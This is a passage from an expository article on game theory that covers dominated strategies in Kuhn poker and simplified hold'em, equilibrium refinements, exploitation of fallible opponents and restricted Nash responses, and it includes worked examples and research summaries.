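The second player cannot average more than 1/24 against the first player's strategy, and the first player cannot average more than −1/24 against the second player's, so the value of the game to the first player is −1/24.

Now suppose the second player bets card 2 after every check. This is not dominated, because it would be a good bluff against someone who folds card 3. But the equilibrium player always calls with card 3, so he loses an extra chip when she holds it. He also loses an extra chip when she has checked card 4, which she does a quarter of the time she holds it. Each of the 12 deals is equally likely, so he loses an extra (1 + 1/4)/12 = 5/48 of a chip a hand on average. This turns the first player's expected loss of 1/24 a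 hand into an expected gain of 5/48 − 1/24 = 1/16.

### A better test for dominated actions

Ganzfried concluded in 2019 that dominance was of almost no use in realistic games. But he counted one action as dominating another only if the worst possible outcome after the first was better than the best possible outcome after the second. His later paper, *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games*, compares average payoffs instead.

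In an example from that paper, one action wins or loses 100 with equal probability, and another always loses 50. The first is better by 50 on average, whatever the opponent does. The older test doesn't detect this because losing 100 is worse than losing 50.

The paper applies the new test to a simplified form of two-player Texas hold'em, in which each player receives two private cards and shares five public ones. The first player puts in 100 chips and the second puts in 200, a forced bet called the big blind. The first player then bets all her chips or folds, and the second player calls or folds. Each player has 169 strategically different starting hands.

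With stacks of 1,600 chips, or eight big blinds, no action is dominated under the older test. Even folding a pair of aces is not dominated, because it loses 100 chips while an all-in bet could lose 1,600. But if the second player calls the bet and the first player wins with probability w, the first player averages 1,600(2w − 1) chips, which is better than folding if w is above 47%. Aces win well over half the time against any hand, so betting them all-in dominates folding.

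The new test determines how to play 85 of the first player's hands and 96 of the second player's, and it does so for more hands as the stacks get shorter.

| Stack in big blinds | Rounds of elimination | First player's undecided hands | Second player's undecided hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 84 | 73 |
| 5 | 4 | 45 | 40 |
| 4 | 4 | 13 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Short stacks help because folding gives up a larger share of the chips a player could lose. The second player loses 200 by folding, so with eight big blinds he should call if he wins more than 43.75% of the time. With three big blinds, he should call if he wins more than a third of the time.

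So dominance can simplify some real forms of poker a great deal. The result does not make dominance more useful in the many-card version of Kuhn poker, though, where comparing averages would leave the counts unchanged. Calling with any card except the lowest is right against an opponent who bets mostly with lower cards, and folding any card except the highest is right against one who bets only with higher cards. Dominance doesn't rule out betting with middle cards either, because the bet can make an opponent fold a better card or call with a worse one.

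All-in-or-fold hold'em is also unusually simple because each player makes at most one decision. The paper's fast method works only for a player's last decision in a hand. Its definition also keeps the player's later choices fixed, which matters when there is more than one decision. For example, a first player in Kuhn poker might plan to fold the Queen to any bet after checking. Betting the Queen averages −1/2, while checking and folding averages less against an opponent who bluffs with the Jack more than half the time, so the bet is not dominated under this definition. It is dominated under the 2013 definition, which allows the alternative plan to include calling.

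### Short matches against opponents who make no mistakes

An opponent in Kuhn poker who avoids all four errors can still call too often with the Queen or bluff too often with the Jack. A first player who uses any equilibrium strategy loses 1/18 a hand to him on average, so she has to deviate from equilibrium to win. Hoehn, Southey and colleagues (2005), in *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker*, studied how quickly she could learn to exploit such an opponent.

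Her best response depends on how often he calls a bet with the Queen (y) and how often he bluffs with the Jack after a check (z). She should bluff with the Jack if y is below 1/3, call with the Queen if z is above 1/3, and bet the King if y is greater than z. These rules divide his possible strategies into six regions, each with its own best response. Hoehn and colleagues drew one opponent at random from each region and kept its strategy fixed.

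One of these opponents called with the Queen 17% of the time and bluffed with the Jack 20% of the time. The best response is to bluff with every Jack, fold the Queen to any bet and check the King. This wins about 0.048 chips a hand on average, or 9.7 chips over 200 hands, while an equilibrium strategy loses an average of 11.1 chips over 200 hands. But the best response would lose half a chip a hand on average to someone who always called with the Queen and always bluffed with the Jack.

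Hoehn and colleagues tested two ways of learning. One estimated y and z from the hands played so far, starting from a weak initial guess. The other chose among six pure strategies and one equilibrium strategy, giving more weight to those that had earned more. After a set number of hands, the learner stopped exploring and played whatever strategy then looked best.

Against the opponent above, the first method needed about 200 hands to come close to the maximum. The second had not reached it after 900. Most of the other opponents took longer to exploit, even though the game has only two unknown frequencies and the opponents never changed their strategies. Full exploitation is therefore unlikely in a short match of a much larger game.

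A partial gain came much sooner. Switching after 50 hands worked well against all six opponents and was still a reasonable choice in matches of 100, 200 or 400 hands. An initial guess worth two imaginary observations did better than one worth 20, because real observations could correct it faster.

Using an equilibrium strategy with α above about 0.23 during the learning phase generally led to larger total winnings than using one with a lower α, although all of them earned exactly the same during that phase. A likely reason is that the first player can only learn how her opponent responds to bets by betting. He holds the Queen and faces a bet in 2α/3 of all hands, or about 11 hands in 50 at α = 1/3. At α = 0 this never happens, so she learns nothing about y.

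A low α does give her more chances to see what he does with the Jack after a check, but she must then guess at half of the best response. Hoehn and colleagues also tried exploring without an equilibrium strategy. To see as many of the opponent's cards as possible, this plan bet every Jack, called with every Queen and bet half the Kings. Against each opponent, either this plan or equilibrium exploration gave the best results.

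Learning is harder still when players alternate seats. In one class tournament, students wrote programs that played 50-hand matches of this game and competed for total chips, so each program saw only 25 hands of an opponent in each seat. Even the gains from an opponent's plain mistakes are hard to detect over so few hands. An equilibrium player with α = 1/6 expects to win about 7 chips from a random player in 50 hands, but the standard deviation is at least 7 chips because every hand ends with one player winning one or two.

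## Chess-like and other sequential games: equilibria that let errors go unpunished

The first player in Kuhn poker can choose between equilibrium strategies that gain from different errors. In other games with several moves, an equilibrium strategy can even lose what it gained from an opponent's error, because it only has to earn the value of the game.

### Two short games

In the following game, the column player moves first. He can stop, which ends the game with 0 for both players, or continue. If he continues, the row player can take 2 from him or take nothing.

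| | Stop | Continue |
|---|---|---|
| **Take** | 0 | 2 |
| **Leave** | 0 | 0 |

The game's value is 0, because he can hold her to 0 by stopping and she can never earn less than that. Both of her plans guarantee 0, so both are equilibrium strategies, even though Leave earns her 2 less than her other plan whenever he continues. An equilibrium opponent never continues, so her plan for that case doesn't affect what she earns against him.

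Take weakly dominates Leave, so she can remove Leave and keep Take, the plan that punishes the error. But the order of removal matters, as it can whenever dominance is weak. Stop also weakly dominates Continue, and if she removes Continue first, her two rows become identical and she can no longer rule out Leave by dominance.

Backward induction, which solves a game from the last move to the first, also avoids this error, because it compares 2 with 0 at her move. It can still miss another kind of error. *Fast algorithms for finding proper strategies in game trees* (Miltersen and Sørensen, 2007) illustrates this with a second game, in which the row player moves first. She can end the game at 0 or let the opponent choose between outcomes worth 0 and 1 to her. Backward induction values both of her moves at 0, but only the second gives the opponent a chance to make a mistake.

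Computed strategies can have both faults, because the standard linear program for large games with hidden information may return any strategy that guarantees the value. Miltersen and Sørensen credit Koller and Pfeffer with first pointing this out.

### Draws, and what two rounds of elimination achieve

Tic-tac-toe is a draw with best play, and all nine opening moves preserve the draw, but they give the second player very different chances to make a mistake.

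| Opening move | Replies that keep the draw | Replies that lose |
|---|---|---|
| Corner | 1 | 7 |
| Edge | 4 | 4 |
| Centre | 4 | 4 |

In tic-tac-toe, if the opponent chooses their first reply at random and both sides play perfectly afterwards, a corner opening wins seven times in eight and any other opening wins half the time. But a corner opening doesn't dominate a centre opening, because an opponent might know the one correct reply to a corner and still answer the centre badly.

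Chess has the same three possible results. Ewerhart (2000), in *Chess-like games are dominancesolvable in at most two steps*, proved that two rounds of eliminating dominated strategies solve any finite game of this kind, meaning a two-player game with opposed interests, no hidden information and three possible outcomes. The length of the game makes no difference. For a game that is drawn with best play, the reasoning can run as follows:

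1. Call a position won if the player concerned can force a win from it. A plan that reaches a won position but might not win from there is weakly dominated by the same plan with a forced win added. After the first round, every remaining plan wins from every won position it reaches.
2. Giving the opponent a won position now always loses. A plan that might do so has no advantage over a corrected plan that keeps the draw, because a player can win only after the opponent errs, and then both plans win. The second round therefore removes every plan that could make such an error against the remaining opponents.

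All the remaining plans draw with one another. If one player can force a win from the start, the first round is enough, because it removes every plan of that player's that does not always win.

Waugh's claim that only dominated strategies lose to an equilibrium player therefore holds in chess-like games, if weakly dominated strategies count as dominated. But a player can draw with every perfect opponent and still miss wins against weaker ones. The first round of elimination removes strategies that miss these wins. The second removes traps that work only if the opponent overlooks a win, though these can be worth trying against a person.

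Neither round helps a player choose between sound openings in tic-tac-toe. Chess has so many complete plans that nobody can carry out even the first round.

### Choosing an equilibrium for a fallible opponent

Game theorists call a rule for choosing among equilibria a refinement. Melvin Dresher published an early one for zero-sum games in 1961. Miltersen and Sørensen, in *Computing Proper Equilibria of Zero-Sum Games*, describe his procedure for the row player:

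1. Find all of her equilibrium strategies.
2. Find the opponent's mistakes.
3. Suppose that he will make one of these mistakes, and keep only the equilibrium strategies that maximise her smallest gain.
4. Repeat with the strategies that remain until they all earn the same.

In their example, a penny-matching game, Bob hides a penny heads up or tails up, and Alice wins it if she guesses correctly. Bob can instead pretend to hide a penny, in which case she wins nothing. The value of the game is 0 because Bob can always pretend, so any way of guessing is an equilibrium strategy for Alice. If Bob makes the mistake of hiding a penny, guessing heads and tails equally often guarantees Alice an average of half a penny, while always guessing heads could earn her nothing. Dresher's procedure therefore selects the equal mixture.

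In Kuhn poker, the same procedure selects α = 1/6, the value at which each of the second player's four errors loses him the same amount.

Dresher's original method lists every corner of the set of equilibrium strategies, and the number of corners can grow exponentially with the size of the game. Miltersen and Sørensen replaced the list with linear constraints, so the number of linear programs grows only in proportion to the number of pure strategies. In 2007 they extended the method to game trees without first converting the tree to a matrix.

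Other refinements assume that players sometimes choose the wrong action by accident. Reinhard Selten's trembling-hand perfect equilibrium (1975) gives every pure strategy a small probability and then shrinks these error probabilities to zero. In two-player zero-sum games, this leaves exactly the equilibria in which neither player uses a weakly dominated strategy.

This idea has several versions for game trees. An extensive-form perfect equilibrium requires every action to have some minimum probability, so a player must allow for her own later slips as well as her opponent's. Eric van Damme introduced the quasi-perfect equilibrium in 1984, in which she allows only for her opponent's slips. Farina and Sandholm (2021), in *Equilibrium Refinement for the Age of Machines*, note that of the two, only quasi-perfect equilibria always exclude weakly dominated strategies.

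Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium (1978) adds an assumption about which errors are likely. If one pure strategy earns less than another, the player chooses it at most ε times as often, and ε then shrinks to zero. Larger errors thus become far rarer than smaller ones. Van Damme showed that Dresher's procedure, applied to each player in turn, finds a proper equilibrium.

### Up or Down?

Miltersen and Sørensen use a small game called Up or Down? to show what this assumption implies. The first player chooses Up or Down. After either move, the opponent can end the game at 0, but if he errs, he loses 1 after Up and 2 after Down. Neither move dominates the other, because the opponent might err only after Up.

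If she goes up with probability p, he loses p on average by erring after Up and 2(1 − p) by erring after Down. The smaller of these losses is greatest at p = 2/3, where both are 2/3. Her only proper strategy is therefore to go up two-thirds of the time, even though he loses twice as much from an error after Down.

The justification is that an opponent who expected Down every time could concentrate on avoiding the error there. Miltersen and Sørensen compare this with expert chess players who vary their openings. But many opponents do not prepare this way. Against someone who errs 10% of the time in either position, always playing Down earns 0.2, while the proper strategy earns 0.133. Playing Up is better only against someone who errs more than twice as often after Up as after Down.

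For games without hidden information, a refined form of backward induction finds proper strategies. When several moves preserve the value of the game and each gives the opponent a chance to err, the method makes each move's probability inversely proportional to the amount the opponent would lose by his least damaging error after it. In tic-tac-toe, the centre opening gets a probability of only 1/13. The other eight squares share 12/13, on average one and a half times as much per square, because the opponent's least damaging errors tend to lose him less after those openings. The probabilities do not depend on how many replies are wrong, so the method does not select the opening that would do best against a random opponent.

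### Matching pennies on Christmas morning

When information is hidden, ruling out weakly dominated plans may not be enough to choose a sensible response to an error. In another version of Miltersen and Sørensen's penny game, Bob must hide a penny and may then openly give Alice another one before she guesses.

The value of the game is 1/2. Bob can keep Alice from averaging more than that by hiding heads and tails equally often and never giving a gift. When there is no gift, she must guess heads half the time, since any bias would let him hold her below 1/2. After a gift, she is sure of at least 1, so she keeps her guarantee of 1/2 however she guesses. The table shows her average winnings for three ways of responding to a gift.

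| Bob's plan | Always guess heads after a gift | Guess equally after a gift | Always guess tails after a gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, no gift | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Tails, no gift | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Heads, gift | 2 | 3/2 | 1 |
| Tails, gift | 1 | 3/2 | 2 |

A standard solver returned the first of these strategies. With it, Alice loses half a penny of her expected gain if Bob has hidden tails. Always guessing heads after a gift is not dominated, because it does better than the alternatives when Bob has hidden heads. It is also part of a quasi-perfect equilibrium. If Bob is equally likely to give a gift by accident after heads and after tails, every response earns Alice an average of 3/2.

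Always guessing heads after a gift is not part of a proper equilibrium. If Alice did so, Bob would lose 3/2 more than the value by giving the gift when he has hidden heads, but only 1/2 more when he has hidden tails. Proper equilibrium assumes that smaller errors are much more common than larger ones, so a gift would almost always mean tails, and Alice should guess tails. Any other bias leads to the same contradiction, which she avoids only by guessing heads and tails with equal probability. Dresher's procedure gives the same answer. If she guesses heads with probability g after a gift, her surpluses against the two gift plans are 1/2 + g and 3/2 − g, and the smaller one is greatest at g = 1/2.

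The proper strategy protects her against a Bob who gives gifts by mistake but hides the penny carefully. If she knew that he gave gifts mainly after hiding heads, she could earn more by always guessing heads and would still be guaranteed the value of the game.

In *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games*, Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) recommend proper equilibrium over quasi-perfect equilibrium for this kind of reason. They prove that finding a proper equilibrium of a game tree has the same complexity as finding a Nash equilibrium, even if the game is not zero-sum.

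### How much refinement gains in practice

*Practical Performance of Refinements of Nash Equilibria in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games* (Čermák, Bošanský and Lisý, 2014) reports the first broad test of these refinements. The researchers used Leduc hold'em (a six-card poker game), a four-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel, and randomly generated games. For each imperfect opponent, they calculated what the best and worst equilibrium strategies would earn, then compared these amounts with the earnings of three refinements and an ordinary computed equilibrium.

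Some opponents were unfinished strategies from two game-playing algorithms, counterfactual regret minimisation and Monte Carlo tree search. Others came from a model of human choice in which people make large errors less often than small ones. A setting in the model adjusts play from random to almost perfect.

The best and worst equilibrium strategies often differed substantially in performance, and the refinements usually came close to the best. The refinements also performed similarly to one another. In Leduc hold'em, the largest difference between any two refinements was 0.03 chips a hand, which occurred against the model of human choice. Against the unfinished strategies, the difference was at most 0.008.

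The simplest refinement only rules out weakly dominated strategies. Of the equilibria that remain, Čermák and colleagues chose the one that earned the most against a uniformly random opponent. It did best against opponents who played almost at random, but in the random games the more elaborate refinements overtook it as opponents improved. Čermák and colleagues recommend it for practical use because it is also much easier to compute.

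In Goofspiel, the refinements' payoffs fell further below that of the best equilibrium strategy when the opponent came from Monte Carlo tree search. Čermák and colleagues attribute this to the opponent mixing the correct pure strategies in the wrong proportions. But no equilibrium strategy gains from wrong proportions alone, so the opponent must have made other mistakes too.

Farina and Sandholm later introduced a refinement that allows for errors only by the opponent, assuming that a computer will carry out its own strategy perfectly. It took roughly a fifth to a quarter as long to compute as a quasi-perfect equilibrium. They applied it to a poker endgame with 21.6 million possible endings, taken from the match in which the program Libratus beat leading professionals.

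The refined strategies usually earned more than equilibrium strategies from two commercial solvers when the opponent played an unfinished strategy from counterfactual regret minimisation. The improvement was around 1% of the game's value or less in Goofspiel and much larger in the poker games. In Liar's Dice, however, a solver sometimes happened to find a strategy that earned more against that opponent. Farina and Sandholm did not test any of the strategies against people.

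The choice among equilibria can matter even against a perfect opponent if a program solves a game in pieces. Many poker programs compute a rough strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint, and then improve the part they have reached. To keep the new strategy safe, they solve an artificial game in which the opponent can either enter that part or accept what he could already earn against the blueprint. If he accepts, the program's strategy for that part doesn't affect the result of the artificial game, so an equilibrium of that game can include poor play there.

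*Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) gives an example in which a player wins 1 by matching a hidden coin, gets 0 by failing to match it, and loses 1 by forfeiting. The blueprint, a strategy computed in advance, forfeits half the time and guesses heads half the time. It averages 0 against heads and −1/2 against tails, although the value is 1/2. The blueprint is still an equilibrium strategy of the artificial game used to re-solve the subgame, so solving that game may not improve it at all. Kubíček and colleagues require the opponent to enter the subgame with at least a small probability, which in their experiments could reduce the exploitability of the overall strategy by more than half.

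### Taking a lost position on purpose

All of these refinements keep the equilibrium guarantee. A player who expects the opponent to make an error may do better by giving up that guarantee, as Rampal (2020) found in two experiments in *Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices*.

In the first experiment, two people took turns removing one, two or three items from a box of nine, and whoever took the last item lost. The second mover can always win by taking enough items to bring each round's total to four, which leaves five items and then one. Before play began, each person chose whether to move first or second, and the computer picked one of the two choices at random and applied it. Winning as first mover paid 500 units, winning as second mover paid 200, and losing paid 50. Because the prizes differ, the game as a whole is not zero-sum, but once the order is settled each player just wants to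 win.

Someone who understands the game can guarantee 200 by moving second. The first mover wins only if the opponent errs. If the opponent errs with probability m, and the first mover wins whenever that happens, moving first earns 50 + 450m on average, which is more than 200 when m is above 1/3.

Rampal gave 74 students 12 rounds of practice against one another. The share who chose to move first, which is the losing position, fell from 78% in the first round to 3% in the last. They then played eight rounds in a group that also included 80 newcomers, and everyone knew whether each opponent was experienced. The trained students were significantly more likely to choose to move first against newcomers. Trained students who moved first won all 15 times that an opponent's error gave them a winning position.

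Trained students who gambled by moving first against newcomers benefited only briefly. They averaged 216 units in the first two mixed rounds, which corresponds to an error rate of about 37%, but the newcomers soon learned, and moving second then earned more. The table shows how often players with a winning position made an error that lost it.

| Items left | Newcomers' first four rounds | All players, all rounds |
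|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20.7% | 10.8% |
| 7 | 24.4% | 12.4% |
| 6 | 14.3% | 8.0% |
| 4 | 5.6% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 4.2% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 0% | 0.4% |

Errors were rare near the end of the game, when players had only a few moves to consider. Rampal found that a model in which people look ahead a limited number of moves fit the choices better than several standard models of imperfect reasoning, though its advantage over one of them was only marginally significant in this experiment.

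A player facing nine items loses to perfect play whatever she does, so backward induction cannot rank her three moves. Most players removed one item, perhaps to keep the opponent as far from the end as possible. The newcomers' error rates suggest that removing two, which leaves seven, would have worked at least as well. The correct reply leaves five items in either case, so a player who chooses the move more likely to cause an error is no worse off if the opponent replies correctly.

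The second experiment used 13 items and did not reveal who had experience. Instead, trained players saw how their opponent had just done in a similar game against a perfect computer. They were more likely to choose to move first if the opponent had lost. The players who had done best in training responded most strongly to this information.

Odds chess, in which the stronger player starts without one of their pieces, presents the same problem on a much larger scale. Programmers have adapted the open-source chess program Leela Chess Zero to play humans at odds of a knight, a rook or a queen. Starting without a queen almost certainly loses against perfect play, so all of the program's legal moves have the same value, a loss, and every plan is an equilibrium strategy.

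Starting elimination with the opponent's plans doesn't help either, because it leaves only plans that always win, and all of the program's plans lose equally against those. To win such games, a program needs some estimate of where people make mistakes. It may have to avoid an exchange of pieces that would make the opponent's task easier, or choose a complicated position over a simple one, even though neither decision changes the result against perfect play.

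## A single decision: when a deviation is worth its risk

A chess program that starts without its queen would already lose against perfect play, so it risks nothing by choosing moves based on a prediction of its opponent's mistakes. In most games, a player who acts on such a prediction gives up part of the payoff that an equilibrium strategy guarantees. Whether that is worthwhile in a single round depends on how likely the prediction is to be right, how much she gains if it is, and how much she loses if it isn't.

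### How sure she has to be

The two-by-three game with no dominated strategies is a convenient test. The column player again pays the row player the number in the chosen cell.

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4 | 0 | −1 |
| **B** | 0 | 4 | 6 |

The row player's equilibrium strategy is to choose A and B equally often. It averages 2, the value of the game, against x and y, and 2.5 against z. Choosing z is therefore a mistake for the column player, even though no other strategy dominates it. If the row player suspects that he will choose z, she can choose B, which wins 6 if she is right but nothing if he chooses x.

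Suppose he chooses z with probability q and x otherwise. B then earns 6q on average, while the equilibrium strategy earns 2(1 − q) + 2.5q = 2 + 0.5q. B is better when 5.5q > 2, which means q must be greater than 4/11, or about 36%.

| Probability of z (otherwise x) | Always A | Equilibrium strategy | Always B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 20% | 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 4/11 | 2.18 | 2.18 | 2.18 |
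| 60% | 1 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| 90% | −0.5 | 2.45 | 5.4 |

The same calculation works for any deviation. Let G be what she gains over her equilibrium strategy if her opponent model (her estimate of how he plays) is right, and L what she loses compared with it if the model is wrong. If the model is right with probability w, the deviation pays on average when wG is greater than (1 − w)L, or

w > L/(G + L).

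Here G is 6 − 2.5 = 3.5 and L is 2 − 0 = 2, which gives 2/5.5 = 4/11 again.

G is the gain over what the equilibrium strategy already earns against the model, including any surplus. If the row player compared 6 with the value of the game instead, she would get G = 4 and a break-even probability of 1/3. If she thought z had a probability of 35%, she would then choose B and average 2.1, which is less than the 2.175 her equilibrium strategy would average.

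A wrong model does not always hurt her. If she expects z and he chooses y, she still wins 4 with B, twice what the equilibrium strategy averages. If she thinks x has a probability of 40% and y and z 30% each, B averages 3 and the equilibrium strategy 2.15, even though z is less likely than the break-even figure of 4/11. That figure applies when x, the worst column for B, is the only alternative to z.

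### Taking a limited risk

The row player can also deviate part of the way. If she chooses A with probability 1/2 − ε/4, for some ε between 0 and 2, she averages

- 4(1/2 − ε/4) = 2 − ε against x,
- 4 − 4(1/2 − ε/4) = 2 + ε against y,
- 6 − 7(1/2 − ε/4) = 2.5 + 7ε/4 against z.

Her exploitability is therefore ε, so the strategy is ε-safe, and for each unit she risks against x she gains 1.75 against z.

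| Exploitability (ε) | Probability of A | Against x | Against y | Against z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.4 | 40% | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 25% | 1 | 3 | 4.25 |
| 2 | 0% | 0 | 4 | 6 |

The break-even probability of z is 4/11 for a deviation of any size, because the expected gain, 7ε/4 × q, and the expected loss, ε(1 − q), are both proportional to ε. A player who trusts her estimate of q and cares only about her average should therefore either choose B outright or not move towards it at all. Limiting ε makes sense if she doubts her estimate or cannot tolerate the full loss.

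### Restricted Nash responses

Below 4/11, A looks better than the equilibrium strategy in the table of averages, but this comparison assumes that the column player chooses x whenever he does not choose z. If he could respond to the row player's strategy, he would answer A with z, and she would lose 1.

*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) assumes that the opponent follows a fixed forecast of his play with probability w. Otherwise he plays whatever strategy is best for him, knowing the player's strategy but not the random choices she makes when following it. The player's best strategy under this assumption, called a restricted Nash response, is an ordinary equilibrium strategy of a modified game in which the opponent must follow the forecast with probability w.

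In their example, a player has a model of a program and faces a new version of it. She might expect the new version to play 75% of hands the same way. The designer could have changed its play in the other 25% in any way, so the player prepares for the worst in those hands.

In the two-by-three game, let the model be "always z" and let p be the probability that the row player chooses A. As long as p is at most 1/2, the column player's best free choice is x, so she averages

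w(6 − 7p) + (1 − w)4p = 6w + (4 − 11w)p.

This rises with p if w is below 4/11 and falls if w is above it. If p is more than 1/2, he changes his free choice to y or z, and she does worse the higher p gets. The restricted Nash response is therefore:

- the equilibrium strategy if w is below 4/11;
- always B if w is above 4/11;
- any strategy with p between 0 and 1/2 if w is exactly 4/11.

With w at 75%, she chooses B and averages at least 0.75 × 6 = 4.5, as long as he chooses z at least 75% of the time. Under the same condition, her equilibrium strategy would guarantee only 2.375, but B guarantees nothing if he never chooses z.

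Johanson and colleagues prove that every restricted Nash response with w above zero is also an ε-safe best response for some ε, meaning that it earns the most against the model among strategies with exploitability of at most ε. To see why, suppose another strategy was no more exploitable than the restricted Nash response but earned more against the model. It would do better when the opponent followed the model and at least as well in the worst case otherwise, so it would have a higher average in the modified game. This is impossible because the restricted Nash response is the best strategy in that game.

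Conversely, every ε-safe best response is a restricted Nash response for some w, but changing w may not be enough to find it. In the two-by-three game, all the strategies in the table of limited risks are restricted Nash responses at w = 4/11. As a player gradually raises w, the strategy she finds jumps from the equilibrium strategy straight to B. If she wants an exploitability of 1, she has to mix those two strategies herself.

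### When a small risk buys most of the gain

The jump occurs because each additional unit of risk adds the same gain. In larger games, a player often has options that gain a lot against the model with little risk. Suppose the row player also has a row C that earns 1.5 against x, 1.5 against y and 5 against z. The column player can still hold her to 2 by choosing x and y equally often. C earns only 1.5 against that mixture, so the row player's only equilibrium strategy is still to choose A and B equally often.

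| Strategy | Against z | Worst case | Exploitability | Restricted Nash response when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B equally often | 2.5 | 2 | 0 | below 1/6 |
| Always C | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | between 1/6 and 3/5 |
| Always B | 6 | 0 | 2 | above 3/5 |

The limits come from comparing averages in the modified game. C averages 5w + 1.5(1 − w) = 1.5 + 3.5w, which exceeds the equilibrium strategy's 2 + 0.5w when w is above 1/6. B averages 6w, which exceeds C's average when w is above 3/5.

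She gives up 1 of the 3.5 units she could gain against z by choosing C instead of B, but she removes three-quarters of the risk. Mixing the equilibrium strategy with B is a much worse way to limit risk, because a mixture with an exploitability of 0.5 earns only 3.375 against z. Johanson and colleagues found a similar pattern in Texas hold'em, where giving up a little of the gain against the model greatly reduced exploitability.

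Restricted Nash responses are also practical to compute in large games. The modified game begins with a random event that decides whether the opponent must follow the model in this hand, and the player does not see the result. Any method that finds equilibrium strategies of large games can solve this modified game. Peter McCracken and Michael Bowling proposed ε-safe best responses in 2004, but their direct method was too slow even for games of moderate size, and they used it only in rock-paper-scissors.

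Statisticians studied the same compromise much earlier. Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, considered how to choose a decision procedure without knowing the true state of the world. Under Abraham Wald's minimax theory, one chooses the procedure with the smallest maximum risk, where risk means expected loss. Hodges and Lehmann instead allowed any procedure whose maximum risk is at most a given amount above that minimum. Among those, they chose the one with the lowest average risk under a distribution of the true state guessed from past experience.

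The given amount corresponds to ε, and the guessed distribution to the model. If the row player guesses z and sets ε to 1, their rule has her choose A 25% of the time. Their problem differs from a game in that the decision-maker faces nature rather than an opponent who looks for her weaknesses, so a limit on the worst case matters more in a game.

### Extending the idea beyond zero-sum games

*Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) applies similar reasoning to games that are not zero-sum. A player assumes that her opponent tries to hurt her with probability ε and otherwise plays what is best for himself. In this paper, ε is therefore a probability rather than a permitted loss.

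In his version of Chicken, each driver gets 0 if both swerve and −10 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If the other driver goes straight with probability s, swerving averages −s and going straight averages (1 − s) − 10s = 1 − 11s. These are equal when s is 10%, so in the mixed equilibrium each driver swerves 90% of the time. A hostile driver always goes straight, so if the probability of hostility is above 10%, swerving is always better. Below 10%, the mixed equilibrium strategy remains part of a safe equilibrium, because the other driver, when not hostile, can still choose to go straight often enough to bring the total probability to 10%.

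In a two-player zero-sum game, a player helps herself exactly as much as she hurts her opponent. A safe equilibrium is therefore an ordinary Nash equilibrium, and in the two-by-three game the row player chooses A and B equally often whatever probability of hostility she assumes. If she suspects that the column player will choose z, she needs a model of how he errs to take advantage of it. Ganzfried notes that a player can replace the hostile strategy with such a model, which makes the safe equilibrium a generalisation of the restricted Nash response.

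### The case for caution

These methods show how to trade safety for profit, but not how much safety a rational player should want. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, von Neumann and Morgenstern argued that a theory of rational behaviour must provide for irrational behaviour by others. They considered a theory incomplete if some players could gain by departing from its recommended rules, especially at the expense of those who follow them. They added that in two-player zero-sum games a rational player is sure of a certain amount, and may get more if the opponent is irrational.

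The row player's equilibrium strategy passes this test, because no column player can hold its average payoff below 2. But passing shows only that the opponent cannot profit from his irrationality. Her equilibrium strategy may not be her best response to it, and against z it earns less than half of what B earns.

Daniel Ellsberg made this objection in *Theory of the Reluctant Duelist* (1956). He argued that the minimax strategy is too cautious for most players and suits only someone who is forced to play and whose sole aim is to lose as little as possible.

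Suppose the row player is 90% sure that the column player will choose z, and thinks he will otherwise choose x. Choosing B would earn her 5.4 on average, and her equilibrium strategy would earn her 2.45. Few people other than Ellsberg's reluctant duellist would keep to equilibrium here, because it gives up almost 3 units on average to avoid a 10% chance of doing worse by 2.

Even a reluctant duellist might not choose the equilibrium strategy in a single round, because it guarantees only an average payoff. If her random draw selects A and he has chosen z, she loses 1. She cannot lose with B, since its lowest payoff is 0. B is therefore safer if she cares about the result of that one round and does not expect him to predict her choice. But if he does predict B, she is certain to get 0, while the equilibrium strategy would still give her an even chance of winning 4.

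Not every cautious rule leads to the equilibrium strategy. Leonard Savage proposed in 1951 that a person who knows nothing about the probabilities should minimise her largest possible regret, meaning the difference between what she gets and the most she could have got. If the row player chooses A with probability p, her expected regret is 4(1 − p) against x, 4p against y and 7p against z. She minimises the largest of these by setting p = 4/11, which makes it 28/11, or about 2.55. Her equilibrium strategy has an expected regret of 3.5 against z. The regret rule therefore has her choose B more often, without any evidence that he will choose z, and leaves her with a guaranteed average of only 16/11, or about 1.45.

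Ellsberg gave a better reason for caution in his later paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), where he argued that reasonable people treat unknown probabilities differently from known ones. Suppose the row player believes only that the column player will choose z with a probability between 20% and 60%, and x otherwise. B could then average anything from 1.2 to 3.6, and her equilibrium strategy anything from 2.1 to 2.3. B averages more at the midpoint, 40%, but she will prefer the equilibrium strategy if she gives enough weight to the low end. If she is certain that the column player never chooses y, she can improve on the lowest average of both strategies by choosing A with probability 6/11, which averages 24/11, or about 2.18, whatever the probability of z.

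### Responding to one's own beliefs

Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, went further than Ellsberg had in 1956 by treating the opponent's choice like any other uncertain event. They argued that a player should assign probabilities to the opponent's options based on her own beliefs, then choose whatever has the highest expected payoff. They wrote that many of game theory's usual distinctions, including the one between zero-sum games and others, appear unimportant from this perspective.

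On this view, the row player never needs her equilibrium strategy. Its average payoff is always halfway between those of A and B, so one of them does better than it unless all three are equal. That happens only when 4P(x) = 4P(y) + 7P(z), where P is the probability that he plays each column. If she has no idea what he will do and considers the three columns equally likely, A averages 1, B averages 3.33, and her equilibrium strategy averages 2.17.

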